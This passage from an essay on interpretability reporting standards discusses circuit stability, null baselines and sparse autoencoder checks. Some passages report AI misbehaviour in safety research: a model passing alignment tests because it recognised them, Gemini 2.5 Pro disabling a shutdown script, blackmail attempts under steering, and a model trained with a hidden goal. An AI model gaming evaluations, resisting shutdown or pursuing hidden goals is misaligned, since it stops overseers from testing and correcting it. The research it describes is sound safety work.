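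*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) describes almost the opposite problem. Nearly all researchers train in mature disciplines with settled measures and methods, and they may bring those instincts to a field that has neither. On this account, newcomers arrive with too many rules, and a checklist could strengthen their habit of reporting familiar numbers whether or not the numbers mean anything. Both problems probably exist, since a self-taught student may never have heard of a null baseline and a trained statistician may run a sound test on the wrong quantity.

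### What developers and regulators rely on

The third argument concerns decisions that affect the public. If developers and regulators base some of these decisions on claims about a model's internals that nobody outside the company can check, the field needs rules before this reliance grows.

In one case from 2025, a developer did rely on such evidence. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector associated with awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations,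 the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Without this step, the audit would have given a much more favourable picture of the model.

The researchers got this evidence by manipulating the model's internals, which they understood very incompletely. Google DeepMind classes the work as using model internals but not as interpretability, so a standard for circuits would not have covered it. A useful rule would require researchers to test whether the vector does only what its label suggests. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it induces bad behaviour the model would never otherwise show, though the team doubts that this happened. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. A checklist for conference papers wouldn't help them, since companies don't submit their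 safety reports to conferences.

Google DeepMind's own examples rely even less on mechanisms. For the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, the company's researchers read transcripts from the model's training and found that the model showed some awareness of being evaluated. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied.

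*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) judged that the field had produced few tools that make leading systems safer in the real world. Developers still generally trained, tested and monitored their models without understanding the internals. The Sonnet case later that year shows that the situation can change quickly, but one steering experiment does not show that developers generally rely on interpretability.

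The premise is weaker still for regulators. An appendix to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* lists several legal demands for explanation. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act calls for systems to be transparent enough that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The appendix links this duty to the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but those maximums apply to practices the Act prohibits. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that if they refuse credit because of someone's spending, they must identify the specific behaviour. The paper acknowledges that such rules require an outcome without specifying the method. A lender could satisfy the US rule with a simple scoring formula and no neural network.

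Sharkey and colleagues hope that regulators will be able to use mechanistic evidence, for instance to investigate incidents or verify that companies obey the law. They also document that lobbyists arguing against AI regulation have already cited the field's modest progress, falsely claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. A reporting standard couldn't stop anyone from making that claim, but it might make the claim easier to rebut if the papers behind it stated their own limits.

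On the other hand, a regulator could mistake a completed checklist for proof of safety, even if its drafters clearly warned against this.

### Rules for a field without agreed units

Waiting would be better because researchers haven't agreed on the basic parts of a neural network. A standard has to name those parts, so one written today must either leave its terms vague or turn one group's guess into a rule.

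Most of the evidence for waiting comes from Sharkey and colleagues, although they don't conclude that the field should wait. They divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. Decomposition is already proving difficult. Attention heads have proved no easier to interpret than single neurons, and some representations seem to span several layers. Sparse autoencoders were expected to provide better units, but nobody has a satisfying formal definition of the "features" they are meant to find.

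The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. Even a very large autoencoder can miss a lot. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. A rule that scored explanations by their number of features would therefore compare counts that may not correspond to anything in the model.

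Supporters of starting now reply that researchers can validate explanations before settling how to decompose a network. Sharkey and colleagues suggest several tests of an explanation: predicting what happens when someone intervenes on the network, accounting for the network's unusual failures, replacing a part with a handmade substitute, and comparing the method with rivals on a practical task. For example, if a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would have refused. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the direction counts as a feature. Sharkey and colleagues also complain that researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they want better validation even while the definitions remain open.

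The field has not settled on its basic units of analysis, which is a good reason to oppose some rules. Requiring two autoencoders to find the same features makes most sense if there is a single correct set. A shared set of test models is also risky, because researchers may develop methods that work on small, convenient models but fail on the ones that matter for safety. The lack of settled units is therefore a reason to oppose standard definitions and scores based on them, but only a weak reason to oppose asking researchers to test a prediction.

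### Cells, spectral lines and numbers that come too early

Olah and Jermyn argue from the history of science that young sciences often discover what exists by looking, and only later learn to measure it well. They argue that if interpretability, which is also young, adopts the habits of mature sciences, its researchers will carefully measure the wrong things. They conclude that researchers should treat qualitative results as fully scientific.

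Their first example is the discovery of cells, a qualitative result that took many decades to lead to quantitative tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Their second is spectral lines, the bright or dark bands that each chemical element produces in light. They write that these became properly quantitative when Niels Bohr connected them with the orbits of electrons. But Johann Balmer had fitted a formula to the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines in 1885, almost three decades before Bohr's model. Accurate measurements can therefore come before the theory that explains them, and can help researchers find it.

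Their deeper reason is that a single number can help researchers choose between a few known explanations but gives little help in finding one that nobody has considered. Physicists who test general relativity against a named rival can look for one quantity on which the two theories differ. But a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain why the Sun shines could not have included nuclear reactions among the candidates.

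Summary numbers can also hide the pattern that would suggest a new explanation. A patch that restores half the gap on average might restore half on every prompt, or all of it on half the prompts and none on the rest. The first result suggests that the component is partly responsible for the behavior on every prompt, and the second that it handles only one kind of prompt. Olah and Jermyn report that when their own group was training sparse dictionaries, summary statistics misled them into thinking a new technique was promising, until they inspected the features. Olah and Jermyn compare some interpretability papers to "cargo-cult science", because the authors measure a metric rigorously without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about.

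Instead of statistics, some researchers rely on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it must reflect something in the object itself rather than noise or an artefact. Examples include Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope and the intricate patterns of weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image model. Such a finding holds up even if the researcher first examined hundreds of uninteresting things and didn't report them.

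Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. They give the example of saliency maps, some of which look highly structured mostly because they reproduce the structure of the original picture. Researchers exposed this kind of problem with a null baseline, in which they randomised a model's weights and found that the maps still looked plausible. To show that a pattern can't be an artefact, researchers have to think of the possible artefacts and rule them out, as several minimal practices require. We also can't infer from two famous successes how often striking patterns have misled people.

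The essay is therefore a strong objection to compulsory metrics but a weak one to controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which comes from the statistical side, even lists the same fault, in which a study measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. For example, a researcher might take a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes a concept.

### The glassmakers of Venice

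At a workshop in December 2025, David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, responded to Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn with a story about the telescope. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts that by 1600 the glassmakers of Murano in Venice had turned their art into a useful trade by making spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of the device in 1609, built his own, and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical value to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

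One argument is that the field should protect research driven by curiosity, because some of the most important discoveries come from questions with no foreseeable use, and people who must justify each project by its use will not ask them. Bau wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that there is a second kind of intelligence to take apart.

A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious. He had long worked on the great questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text to say more about Copernicus. The corrected story supports purposeful research without a practical goal, which is narrower than following any whim.

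Bau was defending curiosity against demands for usefulness and didn't discuss reporting standards. His story about Galileo gives no reason to object to disclosure. Galileo published his observations of Jupiter's moons, and a disclosure rule would have required little more than a good description of his telescope. Required tests that take a lot of computing power are a more plausible threat to curiosity-driven research. A student following up an odd pattern may not have the resources to train an autoencoder five times, and may drop the idea if no conference will consider it without those runs.

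### Methods that may not last

Researchers may abandon a method before anyone finishes writing a standard for it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* discusses this objection as View 5 and argues that general approaches last even when particular techniques don't. The paper predicts that activation patching, steering and circuit discovery will remain in use and that guidelines for them will stay valid, much as good programming habits have outlived many programming tools.

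They support this with the software analogy but give no data on how long interpretability methods stay in use. The names may also remain after researchers stop using the methods they describe. Google DeepMind reports that standard techniques often break on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. Each word involves a random choice, and researchers can't trace gradients back through those choices. A guideline for patching one prediction, such as "Paris" against "Rome", doesn't cover what to patch when a model writes for several pages before it answers. The team also lists self-repair by backup components as one reason interventions don't give clean information.

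*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a better reply to people who expect improved methods to make statistical safeguards unnecessary. Many of the improvements so far were statistical safeguards, which researchers added to one method at a time. For example, researchers used randomised networks as a control for saliency maps in 2018 and for sparse autoencoders in 2025, and found a weakness in both, although the two methods have little in common. Rules about controls like this could still apply after a change of method, while rules about an autoencoder's size or sparsity probably couldn't.

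The proposed platform would also let people revise guidelines at any time instead of waiting for an official new edition. This reduces the danger of obsolete rules but creates a smaller problem, because a study can take a year and its authors need to know which version will apply when they submit it. Dated versions would solve this.

### Judging research by what it can do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a third position, that research should be judged by whether it helps with a task. The team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It instead recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", an important step towards making advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. If the North Star is to stop models behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress evaluation awareness in an existing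 model. The team advises trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the error was still well above zero, and the researchers didn't know what lowering it would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Autoencoders did help discover unexpected things, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a given person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, and made them a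 lower priority.

Google DeepMind, like Olah and Jermyn, trusted a number that didn't track what it wanted. In response, Olah and Jermyn recommend looking more closely at the examples, while Google DeepMind recommends a test outside interpretability.

The pragmatic view supports discipline now but opposes a permanent common measure. Google DeepMind wants researchers to replace a proxy task when it no longer tracks the goal, and warns of Goodhart's law. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

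*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* discusses a simpler version of this view as View 1, which holds that guidelines are unnecessary if a method works in practice. The paper replies that somebody must still define "works", and repeats that steering benchmarks should represent real use. If a method passes its benchmark but fails after deployment, researchers should test it on other benchmarks. Google DeepMind would probably agree, since it asks researchers to keep checking whether their proxy still measures what they care about.

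*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a different objection, that a usefulness test can still produce an artefact if it has no null baseline or estimate of uncertainty. A null baseline shows whether a method also appears to succeed where there is nothing to find. Google DeepMind does ask for baselines, but mostly ones that show whether a simpler method does equally well.

In an auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. Google DeepMind values this work, but notes that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the text. Comparing the interpretability tools with an ordinary text search would show how much they added. As a null baseline, the organisers could also include a model with no hidden goal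 and count how often teams claim to have found a goal in it.

The Sonnet experiment allows a numerical illustration. Steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. Suppose that researchers also steer the model with 20 random directions of the same strength, and that three of them produce a rate of 8% or more. These figures for random directions are invented. By the usual formula for such a test,

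p = (1 + 3) / (20 + 1) = 0.19,

so the rise would be weak evidence about evaluation awareness in particular. If no random direction reached 8%, p would fall to about 0.048, and the explanation would be more credible. Even in the first case the experiment would be useful, because it would reveal that the model can misbehave when disturbed. But it wouldn't show that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

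The pragmatic view also has critics who care little about statistics. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can identify the practical route to a great breakthrough in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The Google DeepMind team had anticipated this objection and thinks it might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to support. The team still expects such work to be over-represented because researchers enjoy it, but it has no count of who is working on what and admits this is hard to judge.

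### Would separating exploration from confirmation settle it?

Most arguments for waiting are about finding hypotheses, while most arguments for starting now are about claims that other people will rely on. An obvious compromise is to apply standards only to confirmatory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this by exempting exploratory work.

Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction between focused and exploratory projects. It advises researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then validate the result with a task or a falsifiable prediction. If they find neither, they may extend the period once. Lindsey, who led the Sonnet work, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear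 goal. The team then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's persona, which raised the testable question of whether strengthening it could make the model harder to trick into unsafe answers. A rule requiring a hypothesis at the start might have ended this project, but the project could have continued under a rule requiring a new test at the end.

One reason to repeat a test on fresh prompts is that a search over many attention heads will flag some by chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Suppose that none of them matters for some behaviour, and that the test wrongly flags a head 5% of the time. A search of all the heads will then flag about seven on average (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Repeating the test on the same prompts will flag the same heads, because the researcher selected them by their results on those prompts. On fresh prompts, the test would flag only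 about 0.36 of these heads again on average (7.2 × 0.05). Fresh prompts don't remove systematic faults, however. If a patch activates a dormant pathway on the first set of prompts, it will probably do so on the second.

The final test must be one that could have failed, however the study is labelled. Google DeepMind lets researchers choose a proxy task after they have seen their results. This is reasonable if the task produces new evidence, but circular if they choose it because they already know it will succeed. Steering allows many such choices. In the Sonnet work, several vectors fully suppressed the model's remarks about being tested without leading it to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, so the researchers had to explore further. Google DeepMind notes that it would be a mistake to optimise for the misbehaviour itself. If a team tried fifty vectors and reported only the one that produced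 the most blackmail, part of the reported effect would come from the search.

The compromise also depends on reviewers honoring the exemption. They may still mark down an exploratory paper for lacking a null baseline. Olah and Jermyn suggest this could happen because scientific culture treats results in familiar formats as safe, and standard deviations on a line plot are easier to defend than a striking picture. The dead-salmon paper doesn't explain how a conference would protect exploratory work, and no one has yet shown how common the problem would be. A conference could find out by running a separate submission track with its own instructions to reviewers.

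Authors may call a weak confirmatory study exploratory to escape the rules. Sharkey and colleagues criticise the habit of presenting hypotheses as conclusions, which suggests that the temptation is real but doesn't show how often authors deliberately mislabel studies. Conferences could reduce the incentive by applying the rules to claims instead of studies. Authors could then propose in an exploratory paper that certain attention heads form a circuit, but they couldn't state this as a finding in the abstract. Lin and Liu's requirement that abstracts state whether a claim is causal would make violations easier to spot, but later authors could still cite the proposal as an established fact.

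Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone behaved well. The compromise assumes that exploration produces only hypotheses, but Olah and Jermyn think a sufficiently striking observation can establish something by itself, as Hooke's did. They accept that people could still argue over how to interpret the curve detectors' weights. They are right that an observation can establish that a pattern exists, at least when nothing else could have produced it, but a claim about what the pattern does for the model needs an experiment.

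### Where the two sides meet

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* makes large concessions to the case for waiting. It says that a free-form start was good for the field, and that exploration should be the norm while good practice remains unclear. It also says that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it. On the other side, Olah and Jermyn welcome quantitative work where it fits, and Bau ends by asking his audience to "keep doing good long-term science". The people also overlap, since Bau and Nanda are both among the many authors of the review by Sharkey and colleagues, and Bau gave feedback on Google DeepMind's essay.

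The arguments for starting now and for waiting differ on whether the field has learned enough to begin. The auditing proposal argues that years of progress and many successful results are enough, but it doesn't say what would be too little. Those years of experience help only if they have taught researchers which checks catch serious errors.

The other open question is whether provisional guidelines would stay provisional. An audit system can't become trustworthy without trials, so somebody has to draft guidelines and apply them to real papers. During those trials, a hurried reviewer could cite a draft guideline as grounds for rejection, and authors would soon start complying with it. The field would then be recommending and enforcing guidelines without anyone having decided that it should. Organisers could guard against this by running the first audits on papers that conferences have already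 accepted, so that a bad guideline couldn't prevent a paper from being published.

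## Experiments on how stable interpretability results are

Researchers can test an interpretability method by repeating an analysis with small changes and checking whether the result changes. They can also run the method on an untrained network, where it should find nothing. Several groups have run checks like these on circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders, and each of the three has failed at least one. Some of these failures would be much easier than others to prevent with a rule.

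### A hundred circuits for one task

In the variance study that proposed the 0.8 bar, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and a version of that Llama tuned to follow instructions. One of their three tasks was the "John and Mary" sentences. Another was subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. In the third, called greater-than, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt.

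The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 when the researchers resampled each dataset 100 times with a bootstrap, 0.790 when they generated new datasets of the same kind, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

These averages don't all cover the same experiments. The table breaks them down and adds the bootstrap runs' circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differed from the full model's.

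| Task and model | Error (bootstrap) | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| John and Mary, Llama | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| John and Mary, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
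| Agreement, Llama | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean of the first five rows | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, which were very simple. GPT-2 Small's perfect score on agreement, where the circuit was a single edge, also raises the other two averages. Over the five combinations that went through all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the circuits were less stable under the bootstrap than the published average suggests.

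Instability matters less in the rows with high error. On the "John and Mary" sentences, the circuits from both Llama models disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. A careful researcher wouldn't publish such a circuit, so its instability is weak evidence about published ones. The greater-than rows are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model on about four prompts in five but still overlapped little with one another. The "John and Mary" circuits in GPT-2 Small are the closest to published work. Their index of 0.67 corresponds to about four swapped edges in a circuit of 20. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 edges from the model's 32,491 would almost never share even one.

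Circuits were much less stable under the bootstrap than on new datasets, which is odd because a bootstrap imitates the drawing of new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable under a change of prompts than particular edges are under sampling noise, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. For the "John and Mary" task in the first Llama model, the error was 0.66 in the bootstrap runs and 0.15 on new datasets, which suggests that the two sets of runs differed in more than the resampling.

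### Where the variation comes from

To find the source of the instability, Méloux and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 Small to measure the exact effect of every edge for each prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they repeated the measurement with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

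An edge's exact effect varies from prompt to prompt, and this variation is a property of the model. A larger dataset makes the average effect more precise but doesn't reduce the variation. With 100 independent prompts and a standard deviation of half the mean, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. Either error would be tolerable for a single edge. But the software keeps only the edges above a cut-off, and if several edges lie close to it, errors of this size can move them in or out of the circuit.

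Approximation error comes from the way a method estimates a patch's effect. Suppose that the output depends on one activation *a* as max(0, *a* − 1), and a patch changes *a* from 0 to 3. The exact effect is 2, because the output rises from 0 to 2. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in *a* by the slope at the starting point, which is 0, so it estimates 0 and the edge appears to have no effect. One variant averages the slopes at the two ends, 0 and 1, and gets 1.5. Another averages the slope at many points along the way and gets 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is correct. More prompts like this one would not correct the first method's error, but a better approximation or an exact intervention would.

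The researchers made exact measurements only for GPT-2 Small, on two of the three tasks. For the Llama models, it is unknown how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the shortcut used in place of exact measurement.

### Nearly disjoint circuits, equally good

Changing the search settings had larger effects than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with a median circuit representing them all. On the greater-than task in Llama Instruct, one circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. It came from a run that differed in how it combined scores across prompts and in what it patched in. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, which implies that they shared three. The difference in size explains part of the low score, because even a 10-edge circuit entirely contained in a 28-edge one would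 score only 0.36. Yet the two circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19.

On the "John and Mary" task in the same model, another change of settings gave an index of 0.071, because the two circuits, with 9 and 6 edges, shared one edge. All seven circuits for this task were small, with 3 to 12 edges, and had errors of at least 0.69, so it seems to matter little which of these poor circuits a method returns.

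In GPT-2 Small, one setting produced a circuit of 5 edges for the "John and Mary" sentences, and another produced a circuit of 20. The two circuits shared only one edge, and their errors were 0.10 and 0.11. A researcher who had tried only one of these settings could have reported a reasonably faithful circuit with no reason to suspect that the other existed.

Some variation between settings is legitimate. When researchers corrupt a prompt with random noise, stronger noise tests which components matter under a larger disturbance, so the answer may differ. In GPT-2 Small, agreement between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. If a paper reports results at only one amplitude, readers cannot tell whether the circuit depends on that choice.

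The disagreement is also confined to a small part of the network. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared, so all the circuits left out the same 98% or more of the edges. A few edges recurred in over 80% of the circuits, and the most common one in about 92%. This fits the idea of a stable core with a varying periphery, a distinction that weighting all edges equally hides.

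The study tested one main family of methods, edge attribution patching and its variants, on tasks with clear linguistic rules. Méloux and colleagues argue that the problem extends to other methods, since any method has to average scores over a finite dataset and then select edges. That is plausible, but other selection rules might reduce small fluctuations instead of amplifying them, and nobody has yet compared them in this way.

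### The salmon and the film reviews

A null baseline can expose faults that resampling cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues showed a dead salmon photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

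The paper reproduces this error with BERT. The researchers gave the model random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each layer, they found the main directions along which activations varied and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, although the network had learned nothing about films or English.

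If there were 600 such correlations, for example, about 30 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. With 300 sentences, a correlation needs to reach only about 0.11 to pass. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests raises that threshold to about 0.225 and would probably remove all the false findings. The researchers deliberately left out this correction to show what a careless analysis produces.

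Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help in harder cases, where the effect is real but its interpretation is wrong. For example, the sentiment probes described earlier easily beat random guessing but not the random copies of BERT, probably because a word like "awful" remains recognisable after passing through random layers.

Not every result fails the comparison between a trained model and random copies. In the experiment on where places are, a probe on the word embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the last of a series of random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers preserved and slightly improved the information, and by the end they scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. Even for sentiment, the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, though not enough to pass the test. A failure to beat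 the random copies may therefore mean that the trained model adds little rather than nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are more exposed to this problem because researchers usually don't know which features the autoencoders should find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with published training histories, using models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made several randomised versions of each model. One replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, another kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training.

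They graded the features automatically with a large language model, which read examples of text on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of the feature. Using only that explanation, the model then judged whether the words marked in new passages were the ones on which the feature was active. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to 0.5.

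This may be partly because random layers preserve structure already present in the text. If an activation is a mixture of two directions, 2f₁ + 3f₂, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives 2(Wf₁) + 3(Wf₂), still a mixture of two directions. An autoencoder can find them and a language model can describe them, even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine which explanation matters more.

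Earlier experiments had given more favourable results. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues likewise found a wider gap in their smallest models, which narrowed as the models grew. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, since a useful chess idea such as a knight fork need not be rare, as an unusual word is. That is a reasonable conjecture, but if it is right, their own result might not extend beyond language.

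The autoencoders may have worked correctly even on random networks. If a random network mostly passes words along, then features that respond to single words describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The usual average score did not show this difference.

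A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. It compared fully trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions that represent features stayed at their random starting points. In the second, they could turn by at most 37 degrees from those points. In the third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's knowledge.

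Each restricted autoencoder could still learn whatever the researchers hadn't fixed. One with random directions, for example, could still learn when to activate them, which may be enough for a good explanation. The close scores therefore don't prove that ordinary training is pointless, but they do mean that a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them into each artificial activation. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four leading designs all accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features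 active for each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the four designs found were common ones. A researcher looking for something a model does rarely, as a safety audit may require, would therefore be wrong to take reassurance from the 71%.

### Whether two training runs find the same features

If an autoencoder finds the model's own features, a second one trained from a different random start should find them too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) proposes measuring this routinely. Its measure pairs up the features from two runs and averages the similarity of the pairs, so identical sets score 1. TopK autoencoders trained on a language model's activations scored 0.80, so inconsistency between runs depends partly on the autoencoder's design. On artificial data, high consistency correlated with recovery of the true features.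 On real data, features that were more consistent across runs also had explanations closer in meaning.

A consistency check would have caught one of the restricted autoencoders that passed the usual tests, the one with fixed random directions. When two sets each contain 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a direction in one set has a similarity of only about 0.1 to its best match in the other. Two such autoencoders would therefore score about 0.1, far below 0.80. The check works only if the runs use different random seeds, because with the same seed the fixed directions would be identical and score 1.

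An average of 0.80 could mean that four fifths of the features match exactly and the rest have no counterpart, or that every feature is 37 degrees away from its partner. Two runs may also agree on the common features and both miss the rare ones. Someone who wants to monitor a model through one particular feature needs to know whether that feature recurs and how closely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relates the stability of individual features to how crowded their surroundings are.

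### When more data cannot help

Most of the remedies so far have been more data, better approximations or a suitable baseline. None of these helps when the evidence cannot single out one explanation, which is the problem of identifiability. In an earlier example, two nodes in a network both copied the input, so either was enough. The same can happen with two different algorithms.

Take an invented network that answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function known as XOR. It has four hidden units:

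h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network answers 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Whole sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit with only h₁ and h₂ checks whether one input is larger than the other. A circuit with only h₃ and h₄ adds up the inputs and cancels the total when both are 1. The two circuits share no edges, and both always give the right answer.

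More data cannot settle which circuit is correct, because only four inputs are possible and both circuits have passed the test on all four. In a larger network, extra prompts give a more precise estimate of how well each circuit fits. If the two fit equally well, the researcher only becomes more certain that they do. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene further on single units, as in the earlier example.

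A stability test can even hide the tie. If the search software always picks the first of two equally good circuits, it will return h₁ and h₂ from every resampled dataset, and the mean Jaccard index will be 1. If it picks at random, with the same network and the same evidence, about half the pairs of circuits will be identical and half will share nothing, so the mean will be about 0.5.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit equally well in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their example was a network that computed XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving roughly 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and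 looked for places where the network could be carrying them out. They tested each candidate by swapping internal values between runs, which is stricter than checking the output alone, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These totals exaggerate the number of rival theories because they count a circuit with one spare connection as a new circuit, and the same algorithm in a different place as a new explanation. But both algorithms matched perfectly, which is enough to establish the problem, at least in this network. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem here either.

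It is much less clear how far this applies to language models. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, which suggests that large networks could have even more. But networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models are very large and also do very many things, so their size could raise the number of explanations while their range of tasks could lower it. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its final layers, which were only three units wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits when searched separately.

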